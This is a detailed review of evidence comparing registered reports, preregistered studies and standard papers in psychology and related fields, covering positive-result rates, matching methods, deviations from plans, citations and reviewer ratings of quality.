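Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science, in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, but their paper is harder to code. The difference in positive rates was not significant at the 5% level when they looked only at each paper's first hypothesis (p = .095), but it was when they included every hypothesis (p < .001). They concluded that registered reports in their field were less likely to support their hypotheses. A coder who took their hypothesis to be that registered reports confirm fewer predictions would probably mark the paper as positive, since partial support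 is enough. But a coder who treated the two analyses as tests of separate hypotheses, and took the one about first hypotheses as the paper's first, would have good reason to mark it as negative.

Better training of coders would not remove this ambiguity, because much of it comes from the papers. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) argues that psychologists rarely specify their predictions precisely enough to make clear which results would refute them, and that this is true even of most preregistered hypotheses. A coder can then do little but accept the authors' verdict. That verdict may be more generous in a standard paper, where authors can choose how to describe a mixed result, than in a registered report, where reviewers compare the conclusions with a plan they have already approved. Some of the 52-point difference may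 therefore come from differences in how authors describe similar results.

### The search phrase

The search phrase usefully excludes most papers that never set out to test a hypothesis, but Scheel and colleagues applied it only to standard papers. A standard paper that used "we predicted that" instead of the search phrase was left out, while a registered report with the same wording could be included. If the search phrase favours successful tests, as it may have done in Fanelli's survey, the 96% is too high. Scheel listed the different sampling procedures among the study's limits.

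Another study gives a rough idea of how much the search phrase might matter. According to Wiseman and Watt, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) took a random sample of articles from the psychological literature and also looked at the first hypothesis in each. Among articles without preregistration, 79% reported a positive effect. The search phrase may not explain the whole 17-point difference between the two teams' figures, because the teams may have judged results differently. But if 79% is closer to the truth for standard papers, the gap with registered reports shrinks from 52 points to 35.

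### Counting only the first hypothesis

Counting only one hypothesis per paper prevents a paper with a dozen hypotheses from dominating the results. Coders also don't have to decide how many hypotheses a paper contains, which can be difficult. When Wiseman and Watt counted every formal hypothesis in a set of parapsychology papers, they initially disagreed on about 15% of the papers, mostly about the number of hypotheses.

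The drawback of looking only at first hypotheses is that authors decide which hypothesis comes first. In a standard paper, they can write the introduction after seeing the results and open with a prediction that succeeded. In a registered report, the order is settled at Stage 1. This suggests that looking only at first hypotheses should exaggerate the difference between the formats.

In sport science it had the opposite effect. Tsai and colleagues compared ten registered reports with 59 traditional articles from the same journals and years, and calculated the share of supported hypotheses in both ways:

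| | Registered reports | Traditional articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis only | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| All hypotheses | 54% | 79% | 25 points |

Counting later hypotheses lowered the success rate in both groups, but more so in the registered reports. Researchers may put their safest prediction first in registered reports too. But there were only ten registered reports, with 41 hypotheses between them, so one or two papers with many failed predictions could have produced the whole pattern. It is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the first-hypothesis rule created psychology's much larger gap.

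Counting partial support as support probably raises the positive rate for both standard papers and registered reports. The rate for standard papers has less room to rise because it is already close to 100%, so a stricter rule might widen or narrow the gap, depending on how many of the standard papers' positive results were only partial.

### Replications and the authors' conclusions

In the data for the 2019 talk, 42 of the 68 registered reports contained a replication of earlier work, compared with none of the 142 standard papers. Among the registered reports, the positive rate was 35.7% for those with a replication (15 of 42) and 53.8% for those without one (14 of 26). This difference was not statistically significant (p = .112), and Scheel warned that there were still too few registered reports to draw strong conclusions about it.

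In a preprint of the full study, Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, which repeat an earlier study's method as closely as possible. This raised the positive rate among registered reports from 44% to 50%, while the rate for standard papers stayed at 96%. Direct replications therefore explain about six points of the 52-point gap. Excluding them gives a fairer comparison for readers interested in new hypotheses.

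Scheel and colleagues also did not compare effect sizes, as *Preregistration in practice*, a later comparison of preregistered and other studies, points out. A registered report that finds a tiny effect and a standard paper that finds a large one both count as positive, so the two literatures could differ by more or less than the positive rates suggest.

Scheel and colleagues also acknowledged that an observational study could not account for other differences between the papers. In the preprint's abstract, they still concluded that psychologists underreport negative results "to an extent that threatens cumulative science", while noting that they had not directly tested whether registered reports reduce bias. In the final abstract, they more cautiously called a reduction in publication bias, false positives or both "a plausible factor". The later wording fits the evidence better, because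 riskier hypotheses in registered reports could also produce a gap between 96% and 44%.

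## Matched comparisons and ratings of quality, 2021 to 2026

A journal that offers registered reports may also be stricter than most about its other papers, for instance by requiring authors to share their data. If so, part of the 52-point gap that Scheel and colleagues found could come from differences between journals. They could do little to check this, because only three of the journals in their data had published both kinds of paper. Later researchers compared registered reports with standard papers from the same journals. The registered reports still confirmed fewer hypotheses, but the gap was smaller.

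### 170 registered reports and 340 matched papers

The largest matched comparison is a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), which gathered 359 registered reports published by October 2020. The reports were hard to find because journals label the format inconsistently. O'Mahony's team discarded 40 papers they had already coded from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* after discovering that it gave a "registered report" number to any paper with a published protocol, whether or not the journal had promised to publish the results.

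For each registered report, the team looked for two standard papers in the same issue of the same journal, or in the issue before or after. They picked the papers closest in topic and design and, where possible, in participant type and sample size. Matching took far longer than planned, so the comparison covers only 170 of the registered reports, all from psychology and related fields such as neuroscience and health, and 340 standard papers. The quality of the matches varied because a single issue often contained nothing very similar. The team rated 36% of the standard papers as very relevant to their registered report, 56% as somewhat relevant and 7% as somewhat irrelevant.

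The team then recorded every hypothesis in every paper, including implied predictions. They found no hypotheses in 99 of the standard papers and 30 of the registered reports, which left 241 standard papers and 140 registered reports. For each of these, O'Mahony calculated the share of hypotheses that the data supported, so a paper with a dozen hypotheses counts as much in the averages as a paper with one.

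| Average share of a paper's hypotheses | Registered reports | Standard papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 35% | 62% |
| Fully or partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Not supported | 51% | 17% |
| Unclear | 3% | 6% |

The gap in full or partial support is 32 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, is about 25 to 39 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The gap is similar, at 27 points, when only full support is counted.

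The median standard paper confirmed 100% of its hypotheses and the median registered report 50%, close to the 96% and 44% in the earlier psychology study. O'Mahony describes the two studies' results as very similar, but that is true only of the medians. A median of 100% means only that at least half of the standard papers confirmed all their hypotheses. Averages are a fairer comparison, and standard papers confirmed 78% of their hypotheses on average, well short of 96%.

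The rate of positive findings in registered reports was 46% in the matched sample and 45% in the full collection, which includes papers from fields such as cancer biology and finance. Both are close to the earlier figure of 44%, but this only weakly confirms it because the earlier and later samples overlap.

O'Mahony found that, on average, 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 68% of those in a standard paper were clearly identifiable, and the coders had to infer the rest. O'Mahony had expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more plainly, because Stage 1 reviewers are supposed to insist on clear ones. The measure covers only whether a reader could recognise a prediction, which could still be vague. O'Mahony suggests that HARKing may have raised the percentage for standard papers, since it is easy to write a clear hypothesis once the results are in.

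### Weak points in the thesis

The coders knew which papers were registered reports. Hiding this would have meant blacking out parts of the text, which the team considered impractical. A coder who expected registered reports to fail more often could have read a mixed result as a failure in a registered report but as partial support in a standard paper.

Mixed results seem to have been hard to judge. Two people independently coded a small set of papers and recorded their disagreements for 27 of them. They had more than one major disagreement per paper, mostly about the hypotheses or which part of the paper a hypothesis belonged to. Most of the sample had no second coder, and O’Mahony usually rechecked the coding alone. The study was not preregistered, because the coding rules developed as the work went on. One of the thesis supervisors was Chris Chambers, who introduced the format at *Cortex*.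 O’Mahony does not seem to have published the comparison in a journal.

The analysis also made limited use of the matching. O'Mahony compared the registered reports as a group with the standard papers, rather than comparing each report with its two matched papers. Many of those matched papers had dropped out anyway because they contained no hypothesis.

Although the two groups of papers were closely matched on topic, they differed in the kind of work they reported. Half of the registered reports contained some kind of replication, compared with 31% of the standard papers, and 28% contained a direct replication of other researchers' work, compared with 3%. The support rates in the table include papers with replications. In the earlier psychology study, removing direct replications raised the registered reports' rate by six points, so a similar correction here would probably leave most of the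 gap.

Registered reports also had more careful sampling. O'Mahony found a power analysis in 43% of them and 13% of the standard papers. The typical registered report had 141 participants after exclusions, compared with 96 in the typical standard paper, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .13).

Registered reports and standard papers also differed in their manipulation checks, which test whether an experiment worked as intended, for instance whether a sad film made people sad. About a third of registered reports had at least one check, against 18% of standard papers. Among papers with checks, the average share that succeeded was 77% in registered reports and 95% in standard papers. Perhaps more of the experiments in registered reports went wrong, but researchers can also leave a failed check out of a standard paper, which is hard to do in a registered report once the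 check is in an accepted plan.

### Comparing 24 papers with their plans

To detect HARKing, a researcher needs to know what the authors predicted before they had results. O'Mahony and a master's student, Molly White, chose 12 registered reports in cognitive psychology and neuroscience whose Stage 1 plans were public. None of the 24 standard papers matched to them had a plan to check, so White found 12 standard papers reporting preregistered studies on similar subjects.

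The pair compared the hypotheses in each plan with those in the finished article. They counted a hypothesis as HARKing if the authors had added it, removed it or changed its meaning, but not if they had only reworded it. They found HARKing in four of the 12 preregistered papers and in none of the registered reports.

O'Mahony reports a significant difference (p = .028), but the chi-square test used is unreliable with so few papers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = .09 for the same counts. Finding no cases in 12 papers is also compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The format's rules would lead anyone to expect this result, but the evidence for it is weak. It is also of little use for judging ordinary papers, because authors who preregister know that readers can catch them changing their hypotheses, and those who file no plan may do so more often.

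### Ten registered reports in sport and exercise science

Tsai and colleagues counted positive results in sport and exercise science in a study that was itself a registered report. In late 2024 they searched two databases for the term "registered report" and screened 4,693 records. Only 14 were worth reading in full, and ten of those were registered reports with at least one hypothesis.

Their result for first hypotheses, 70% against 86%, corresponds to seven of ten registered reports and 51 of 59 standard papers. They call this difference "marginally significant" (p = .095) in the abstract. A one-sided test based on a large-sample approximation gives that p-value for these counts, while a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives about .19. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten runs from 40% to 89%, so the data are consistent with both a very large gap and no gap. The result for all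 hypotheses, 54% against 79%, looks much more certain, but it comes from the same ten registered reports.

Another study raises doubts about the standard papers' figure. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of 2,006 articles from 19 sports science journals, found a hypothesis in 1,206 of them and reports that the results supported it in only 55.5% of those, far below 86%. The survey may have used a stricter definition of success, because the articles averaged 1.5 hypotheses each, of which 1.0, or about two-thirds, received support. The registered reports' 54% would be about 13 points below two-thirds, roughly half the gap that Tsai and colleagues found.

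The survey covers different journals, and about a tenth of its articles were preregistered, so it is not a direct substitute for a matched sample. Still, it shows how much a field's normal success rate can depend on which papers researchers collect and how they count. Tsai and colleagues found that standard papers were less positive in sport science than in psychology (p = .014), but warned that differences in publication dates, selection and matching could have produced this result.

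### The gaps side by side

The parapsychology papers from 1976 to 1993 belong in the same comparison, since both kinds appeared in a single journal.

| Field and study | Matching | Unit counted | Registered reports | Standard papers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Scheel and colleagues | Same period only | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% | 52 |
| Psychology and related fields, O’Mahony | Journal, date and topic | Average share of each paper's hypotheses | 46% | 78% | 32 |
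| Sport and exercise science, Tsai and colleagues | Journal and year | First hypothesis | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Sport and exercise science, Tsai and colleagues | Journal and year | All hypotheses | 54% | 79% | 25 |
| Parapsychology, Wiseman and colleagues | Same journal | All hypotheses, significant or not | 8.4% | 28.4% | 20 |

The gap in positive findings between standard papers and registered reports is 52 points in the only comparison whose papers came mostly from different journals, and between 16 and 32 points in the others. Within psychology, the gap narrowed almost entirely because the rate for standard papers fell from 96% to 78%. The rate for registered reports rose by two points.

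Matching papers by journal may not explain all of the narrowing, because O'Mahony's thesis also dropped the search phrase "test the hypothesis" and counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. Schäfer and Schwarz's unmatched sample, also collected without the phrase, had a similar rate of 79%, so the search phrase may explain more of the narrowing than the choice of journals does. The unit of analysis also affects the rate, as the two rows for sport science show.

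The smaller gaps are still substantial. In the matched psychology papers, the average share of unsupported hypotheses was 51% in registered reports, three times the 17% in standard papers. In sport science, it was about twice as high in registered reports on either count. The parapsychology gap is only 20 points because even the standard papers had a low success rate, but that rate was still more than three times the rate for registered reports. Any explanation of why registered reports confirm fewer hypotheses has to account for differences of about this size, but probably not for a gap of 52 points.

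### Citations

Some editors worry that publishing more null results could lower their journal's impact factor, because other researchers may not cite them. The impact factor is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, and many researchers use it to judge prestige despite its well-known flaws. In *Evaluating Registered Reports*, an early comparison from 2017, Hummer and colleagues found that registered reports received about as many citations as other papers, and possibly slightly more.

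O'Mahony repeated the citation comparison with the 170 registered reports and 340 standard papers, averaging the counts from Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science. The median was 12.5 citations for registered reports and 12.6 for standard papers. There was no sign that registered reports reduced a journal's citations, or that they had the slight advantage Hummer and colleagues had thought possible.

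Positive results attracted more citations in both standard papers and registered reports. O'Mahony had predicted this for standard papers but hoped that it would not hold for registered reports, because their reputation should rest on the question and the methods. After adjustment for year of publication, the correlation between citations and the share of hypotheses with full or partial support was 0.12 in standard papers and 0.25 in registered reports. When only fully supported hypotheses were counted as positive, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.15, respectively.

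These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how papers rank by citations, which helps to explain how registered reports can contain many more null results without being cited less overall. But the relationships suggest that the bias towards positive results continues after publication, when researchers choose what to cite. O'Mahony also raises the possibility that researchers find many null results less informative. It isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations using the data, because the thesis did not compare citations with the quality of the studies.

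Papers with more supported hypotheses did not appear in journals with higher impact factors, whether they were registered reports or standard papers. This is a little surprising for standard papers, since earlier research had found that cancer trials with positive results tended to appear in more prominent journals.

### Reviewers' ratings on 19 criteria

A low rate of positive findings does not show that the research is good. A careless experiment with a faulty questionnaire will often miss a real effect, so a journal could lower its positive rate to 44% by publishing bad work. People have to read registered reports and judge their quality to find out whether they are better research.

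In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) recruited 353 researchers to rate the quality of 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparison papers. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest were on similar topics and had appeared in the same journals at around the same time. Each researcher reviewed one registered report and one comparison paper, in random order, on subjects they knew about.

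The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the rating procedure. Where a paper contained several studies, reviewers assessed the last one. They first read the introduction, preliminary evidence and methods. Before seeing any results, they gave eight ratings on matters such as the rigour of the methods and whether the research would be important whatever it found. They then read the results and discussion and gave seven more, including ratings of the rigour of the analysis and how much they had learned. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four ratings of the whole paper. This order imitates registered-report review and prevents an exciting result from influencing the ratings of the methods.

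Registered reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria. The size of the advantage varied a good deal, on a scale that runs from −4 to +4:

| Criterion | Average advantage of registered reports |
|---|---|
| Rigour of the methods | 0.99 |
| Rigour of the analysis | 0.97 |
| Overall quality of the paper | 0.66 |
| Average of all 19 criteria | 0.46 |
| Creativity of the methods | 0.22 |
| Novelty of the question | 0.13 |

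The differences in creativity and novelty were small enough to be due to chance. If registered reports were much duller, a comparison of this size would probably have shown some sign of it. This matters because a common fear about the format is that cautious reviewers will approve only dull studies. The advantages in rigour were the largest, which fits with reviewers being able to have flaws corrected at Stage 1.

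The main problem is that most reviewers correctly identified which papers were registered reports, as O'Mahony points out, even though the researchers tried to conceal it. A reviewer who admires registered reports may rate one highly for rigour simply because of its format. The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021) notes that reviewers who were sceptical or neutral about the format also rated the two kinds of paper similarly for importance, novelty and creativity. This eases the worry that registered reports are duller, but it is less help with the ratings of methods and analysis, where bias in favour of the format would matter most.

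Careful researchers might also be more likely to choose registered reports. Comparing these with standard papers by the same lead authors removes stable differences between researchers, and the sample sizes suggest that this was necessary. According to O'Mahony, the median sample was 118 in the standard papers by the same authors and 78 in those from the same journals, so people who write registered reports may run larger studies in any format. Even with this comparison, authors could still save their best-planned projects for registered reports.

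Soderberg and colleagues called their findings preliminary. Errington, one of the lead authors, stressed that nobody had randomly assigned studies to a format, so the conclusion depends on how well the comparison papers were chosen. Errington was also research director at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, which argues for the format in preclinical neuroscience, concludes from the ratings that registered reports are at least no worse than standard papers and may be better in some respects. That caution seems about right, because the raters could often guess the format.

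The public seems less impressed by registered reports than the reviewers were. O'Mahony cites a large study by Costa and colleagues (2022) in which members of the public considered the findings of registered reports no more credible than those of standard papers, however plausible the findings were.

The Center for Open Science set out a plan for a randomised trial in its *NSF Science of Science proposal randomized trial of registered reports* (2022), written for the US National Science Foundation. Assigning authors to a format at random, instead of letting them choose, would stop careful authors, or authors with doubtful hypotheses, from collecting in one group. Reviewers could still recognise a registered report, so a trial that relied on ratings would need better blinding.

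## Preregistration without a promise to publish, 2019 to 2026

Preregistration is an easier way for researchers to commit to a plan than a registered report. They file a time-stamped plan in a public repository before they see the data, then submit the finished paper to a journal in the usual way. Nobody has to review the plan, and no journal gives in-principle acceptance. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Center for Open Science's repository held 38 preregistrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019. There were still fewer than 500 finished registered reports by then.

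Most of the evidence suggests that preregistration without a promise to publish lowers the rate of positive results much less than a registered report does. If it lowered the rate as much, the months of Stage 1 review would be hard to justify.

### Two comparisons in psychology

Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 900 articles without preregistration, drawn at random from 90 psychology journals, with all 93 suitable preregistered articles they could find. From each article they took the first result that clearly addressed its main question. This result was significant in 64% of the preregistered articles and 79% of the others.

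The preregistered effects were also much smaller. Schäfer and Schwarz expressed effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median effect was 0.16 with preregistration and 0.36 without. In an experiment with two equal groups, these correlations correspond to differences between the group means of about 0.3 and 0.8 standard deviations.

Schäfer and Schwarz blame publication bias and practices such as p-hacking for inflating the larger figure, but the two sets of papers differed in other ways. More than half of the preregistered papers were replications, and the standard papers went back as far as 1912. The gap in effect size came mainly from studies that compared different groups of people, where the median was 0.12 with preregistration and 0.34 without. In studies that tested the same people under several conditions, the medians were 0.31 and 0.38. Studies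 of this second kind usually have more power, so researchers may have less need to p-hack.

Sixteen of the 93 preregistered papers in the sample described themselves as registered reports. If 44% of those were positive, as in the comparison by Scheel and colleagues, about 68% of the remaining preregistered papers would be positive.

*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, summarises a 2024 comparison by van den Akker's team that excluded registered reports. The team matched each of 193 preregistered studies with a non-preregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same sources. The preregistered studies had all earned a journal's badge or a prize from the Center for Open Science. The team predicted that preregistered studies would have fewer positive results, smaller effects, fewer statistical errors, more power analyses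 and larger samples.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Results with an error that changed the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Only the differences in power analyses and sample size were statistically significant. For positive results, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the averages and standard deviations runs from about 6 points lower with preregistration to 8 points higher. A drop of 15 points, like the one Schäfer and Schwarz found, therefore looks unlikely, but a small drop is still possible.

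The 69% is almost the same as the 68% in Schäfer and Schwarz's sample after registered reports are removed. The two studies differ mainly in their figures for standard papers, which are 79% in one and 68% in the other.

This may result from how van den Akker and colleagues counted. For preregistered studies, they looked up each planned hypothesis and took the first matching result. The comparison papers had no plan, so they counted every result except checks and tests labelled exploratory. They think including less important results lowered the rate of positive findings in those papers. If so, the papers' main hypotheses were supported more than 68% of the time, and preregistration may have had a benefit that doesn't show up in this comparison.

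The team also suggested that larger samples could have raised the positive rate in preregistered studies and cancelled out a reduction in p-hacking, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. Another possibility they raised is that researchers who choose to preregister may be more junior or more conscientious than others. They attributed the contrast with earlier work to the registered reports included in the earlier samples.

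Two studies from 2026 found lower rates of positive findings with preregistration. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports full support for the hypothesis in 46% of preregistered articles and 57% of the others, and no support in 28% and 15%. Its researchers considered the gap in full support too small to matter, although they had planned their sample on the assumption that a 10-point difference would be meaningful. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of studies linking brain measures to psychological traits, found at least one significant result in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of the others. Only 26 of the 515 studies mentioned a preregistration, so the 81% figure is very uncertain.

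### Plans that leave the choices open

Without Stage 1 reviewers to object, a plan can leave room for p-hacking, for instance if it includes the step "remove outliers" but doesn't define an outlier. Bakker and colleagues measured how much freedom researchers had left themselves in 53 plans written in a loose format with little guidance and 52 written on a form with 26 questions. Staff at the Center for Open Science had checked the plans in the second group for completeness. Two coders scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit. A choice scored 0 if the plan left it open, 1 if the plan partly restricted it, 2 if the plan allowed only one reading, and 3 if the plan also explicitly ruled out doing anything else.

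The median score was 0.57 for plans in the loose format and 0.81 for plans on the form, and the highest score was 1.47. The form helped most where it included a direct question. For example, 81% of the loose plans did not cover how to handle missing data, compared with 29% of those written on the form. But 58% of the plans on the form still had no rule for outliers.

The scoring was harsh. Every plan scored zero on three of the 29 choices because no researcher had promised in writing not to do things such as add another main outcome. Many researchers would think that filing a plan already implied that promise. Bakker and colleagues accept that their strictness partly explains the low scores.

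The two coders also counted the hypotheses in each plan, a simpler measure that is harder to dismiss. They agreed on the number for only 15 of the 105 plans (14%). A sentence such as "music and sleep will improve memory and mood" might contain one hypothesis or four. If readers cannot tell how many predictions a plan contains, they will struggle to notice when the paper omits one.

### Departures from the plan

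Researchers can also write a clear plan and then not follow it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the 23 articles that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The team set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans, either because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis.

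Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 contained at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. Three parts of the plan changed most often:

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
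| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some deviations were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and reported the error. Other deviations gave the researchers more room to influence the results. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and five left out planned analyses. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the authors, some explained that reviewers had suggested changes. Others had not mentioned details they thought were routine, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address.

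Claesen and colleagues stress that a deviation is not evidence of p-hacking, and that following a bad plan exactly would be poor science. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so they were more likely to find deviations from precise ones. The studies they examined were some of the first preregistered in psychology, and practice may have improved since. They cite a review by Heirene and colleagues of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020, in which 65% had undisclosed deviations but adherence improved over time.

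Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues later checked 300 psychology studies against their plans. The plans were clearest about how variables would be measured, and researchers followed that part most faithfully. The inconsistencies were mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria, which largely matches what Claesen's team had found.

Changes to the hypotheses matter most for the rate of positive results. An earlier project by van den Akker's group, *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. It found that 52% of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis and 57% added one. In 18%, a hypothesis changed direction, which can turn a failed prediction into a confirmed one. In sports science, 134 preregistered articles had a hypothesis, and for 93 of them the plan contained a different hypothesis or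 none.

The 193 preregistered studies in the matched comparison came from this collection of 459. Their 69% positive rate covers only planned hypotheses with results in the published paper. If most of the omitted hypotheses had failed, the rate for all planned hypotheses would be lower.

### Journals still see the results

Even if researchers write precise plans and follow them, editors can reject the paper because the results are dull. Suppose that half of all preregistered hypotheses are true, that the studies have 80% power and that nobody p-hacks. The studies will then produce 42.5% positive results. If journals publish all of these but only a third of the negative ones, 69% of the published results will be positive. This matches the rate that van den Akker and colleagues found, though other assumptions would also produce it. Their result could therefore occur whether preregistration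 stopped p-hacking completely or did nothing.

Since 2012, the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a registry for parapsychology studies that reviews plans and publishes results but has no agreement with any journal. Its administrators ask for changes to almost every plan, and researchers cannot alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt compared the registry's studies with unregistered ones from the same journals and years. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies and 95 of 204 (46.6%) in the others. At least one hypothesis was supported in 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the unregistered ones.

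Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when plans receive serious scrutiny and remain public. Their evidence fits this, but the registry also invites researchers to post their results whether or not a journal publishes them. Some of the difference may come from failures that would otherwise have gone unreported, and the study can't separate this from the effect of reviewing plans. Some failures may still be missing, since only 38 of the 53 registered studies that set out to test a hypothesis had posted results. Watt also helped to found the registry, and researchers chose whether to use it.

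### Heart trials and economics

Medicine provides a before-and-after comparison. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and none of the 30 earlier ones were. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and two of the later ones (8%). Some other heart-related measure improved significantly in 12 of the later trials, so researchers free to choose their main outcome afterwards might have reported almost as many successes as before. A shift towards more demanding outcomes does not explain the fall, because the number of trials showing a benefit also fell, from seven of 14 to one of 21,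 among those whose main outcome was death or a clinical event such as a heart attack. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain it, because nearly all trials of this size get published. But Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Over the same period, ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials.

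Economists have been able to separate the effect of registering a study from that of writing a detailed plan. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information about a trial, and an analysis plan is optional. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

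As one test, Brodeur and colleagues looked at results close to the threshold for significance. Without p-hacking or publication bias, about as many results should fall just short of the threshold as just past it. If researchers adjust their analyses until a near miss becomes significant, or journals reject near misses, too many results will fall just past it. The study found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but trials with an analysis plan showed less of both around the 5% threshold.

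The content of the plan seems to matter more than the act of filing it, but the evidence comes from only 44 articles with plans. Economists who volunteer a detailed plan may be more careful anyway, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. They also found relatively little p-hacking in these trials to begin with, so plans might help more in other kinds of research. They call their study exploratory because they could not prove they had filed their plan before starting the analysis.

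### Weak theories and severe tests

Some psychologists think even a precise plan misses the field's main problem. In *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject two arguments for the practice. The stronger argument is that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the extra false positives that come from running many tests. The weaker one is that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely represents the theory, and that filing a plan does nothing to improve that connection. They also see little reason to expect researchers to develop better theories just because they have to preregister.

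If a theory holds only that music affects memory by changing people's mental state, its supporters can attribute a better score to relaxation and a worse one to distraction, whatever the preregistered prediction was. In the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration*, van Rooij, one of Szollosi's co-authors, argues that psychologists need to explore possible explanations before they preregister studies. Many explanations fit simple laboratory tasks but fail in more complex situations, just as a multiplication method can work for 2 × 50 but not for 86 × 27.

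Daniël Lakens, who worked with Scheel on the 2021 comparison, defends preregistration on different grounds. In *The value of preregistration for psychological science* (2019), he argues that its purpose is to let other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how capable it was of showing that a prediction was wrong. For example, if a researcher measured anxiety with three questionnaires but reported only one, a reader with the plan can check whether the researcher chose that one in advance, though the plan does not make the test itself any better.

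Lakens acknowledges that this matters only to people who want to test predictions severely. Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) supports the argument and the view that preregistration needs a justification from the philosophy of science.

SIPS's *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, argues that researchers should preregister even if anyone could work out their prediction from a strong theory, because few people have the skills or time to check whether a theory is strong.

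Szollosi and Lakens can both be right, because Szollosi and colleagues ask whether a result bears on a theory, while Lakens asks whether readers have good reason to believe the result. Bem had no good theory of how precognition might work, and a preregistered plan would not have given him one. But it would have helped readers see which choices in his nine experiments he made before he had the data.

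The evidence on deviations is a more serious problem for Lakens's argument. Rubin (2025) argues that if researchers may depart from a preregistered procedure, readers can judge its severity no better than they could without preregistration. That seems too strong when researchers disclose the change. In the matched comparison, van den Akker and colleagues departed from their plan by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect. They explained why and reported the analysis both ways, so readers can see that the change made almost no difference to the result. Readers of the 24 studies with undisclosed deviations could have made that judgement only by finding each plan and comparing it with the paper.

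## What explains the drop in confirmed hypotheses

Psychologists have offered two kinds of explanation for why registered reports confirm fewer hypotheses than standard papers. One is that registered reports reflect ordinary research more accurately, because journals cannot reject them for null results and authors gain less from p-hacking and HARKing. The other is that researchers use registered reports for different work, such as replicating doubtful findings or testing predictions they half expect to fail. If this second explanation accounted for the whole gap, standard papers could be reporting their results accurately and confirming more hypotheses because those hypotheses were easier to confirm.

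Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of standard papers confirmed their hypothesis, which is too high for differences in the research to explain the whole gap between standard papers and registered reports. Such differences could still explain part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

### How many of the hypotheses are true

The formula for the share of positive results can be rearranged to estimate the base rate:

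**base rate = (share of positive results − significance level) ÷ (power − significance level)**

If studies have 90% power and use a 5% significance level, the 44% rate of positive results in registered reports implies that about 46% of their hypotheses are true. The same calculation for the 96% rate in standard papers gives 107%, which is impossible. Selection or flexible analysis must therefore have raised the rate in standard papers, unless their power was far higher than researchers believe.

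These figures are based on the assumptions that each hypothesis gets one test, that all true effects are equally easy to detect, and that registered reports are free of bias. Because coders counted partial support as positive, 46% is probably slightly too high.

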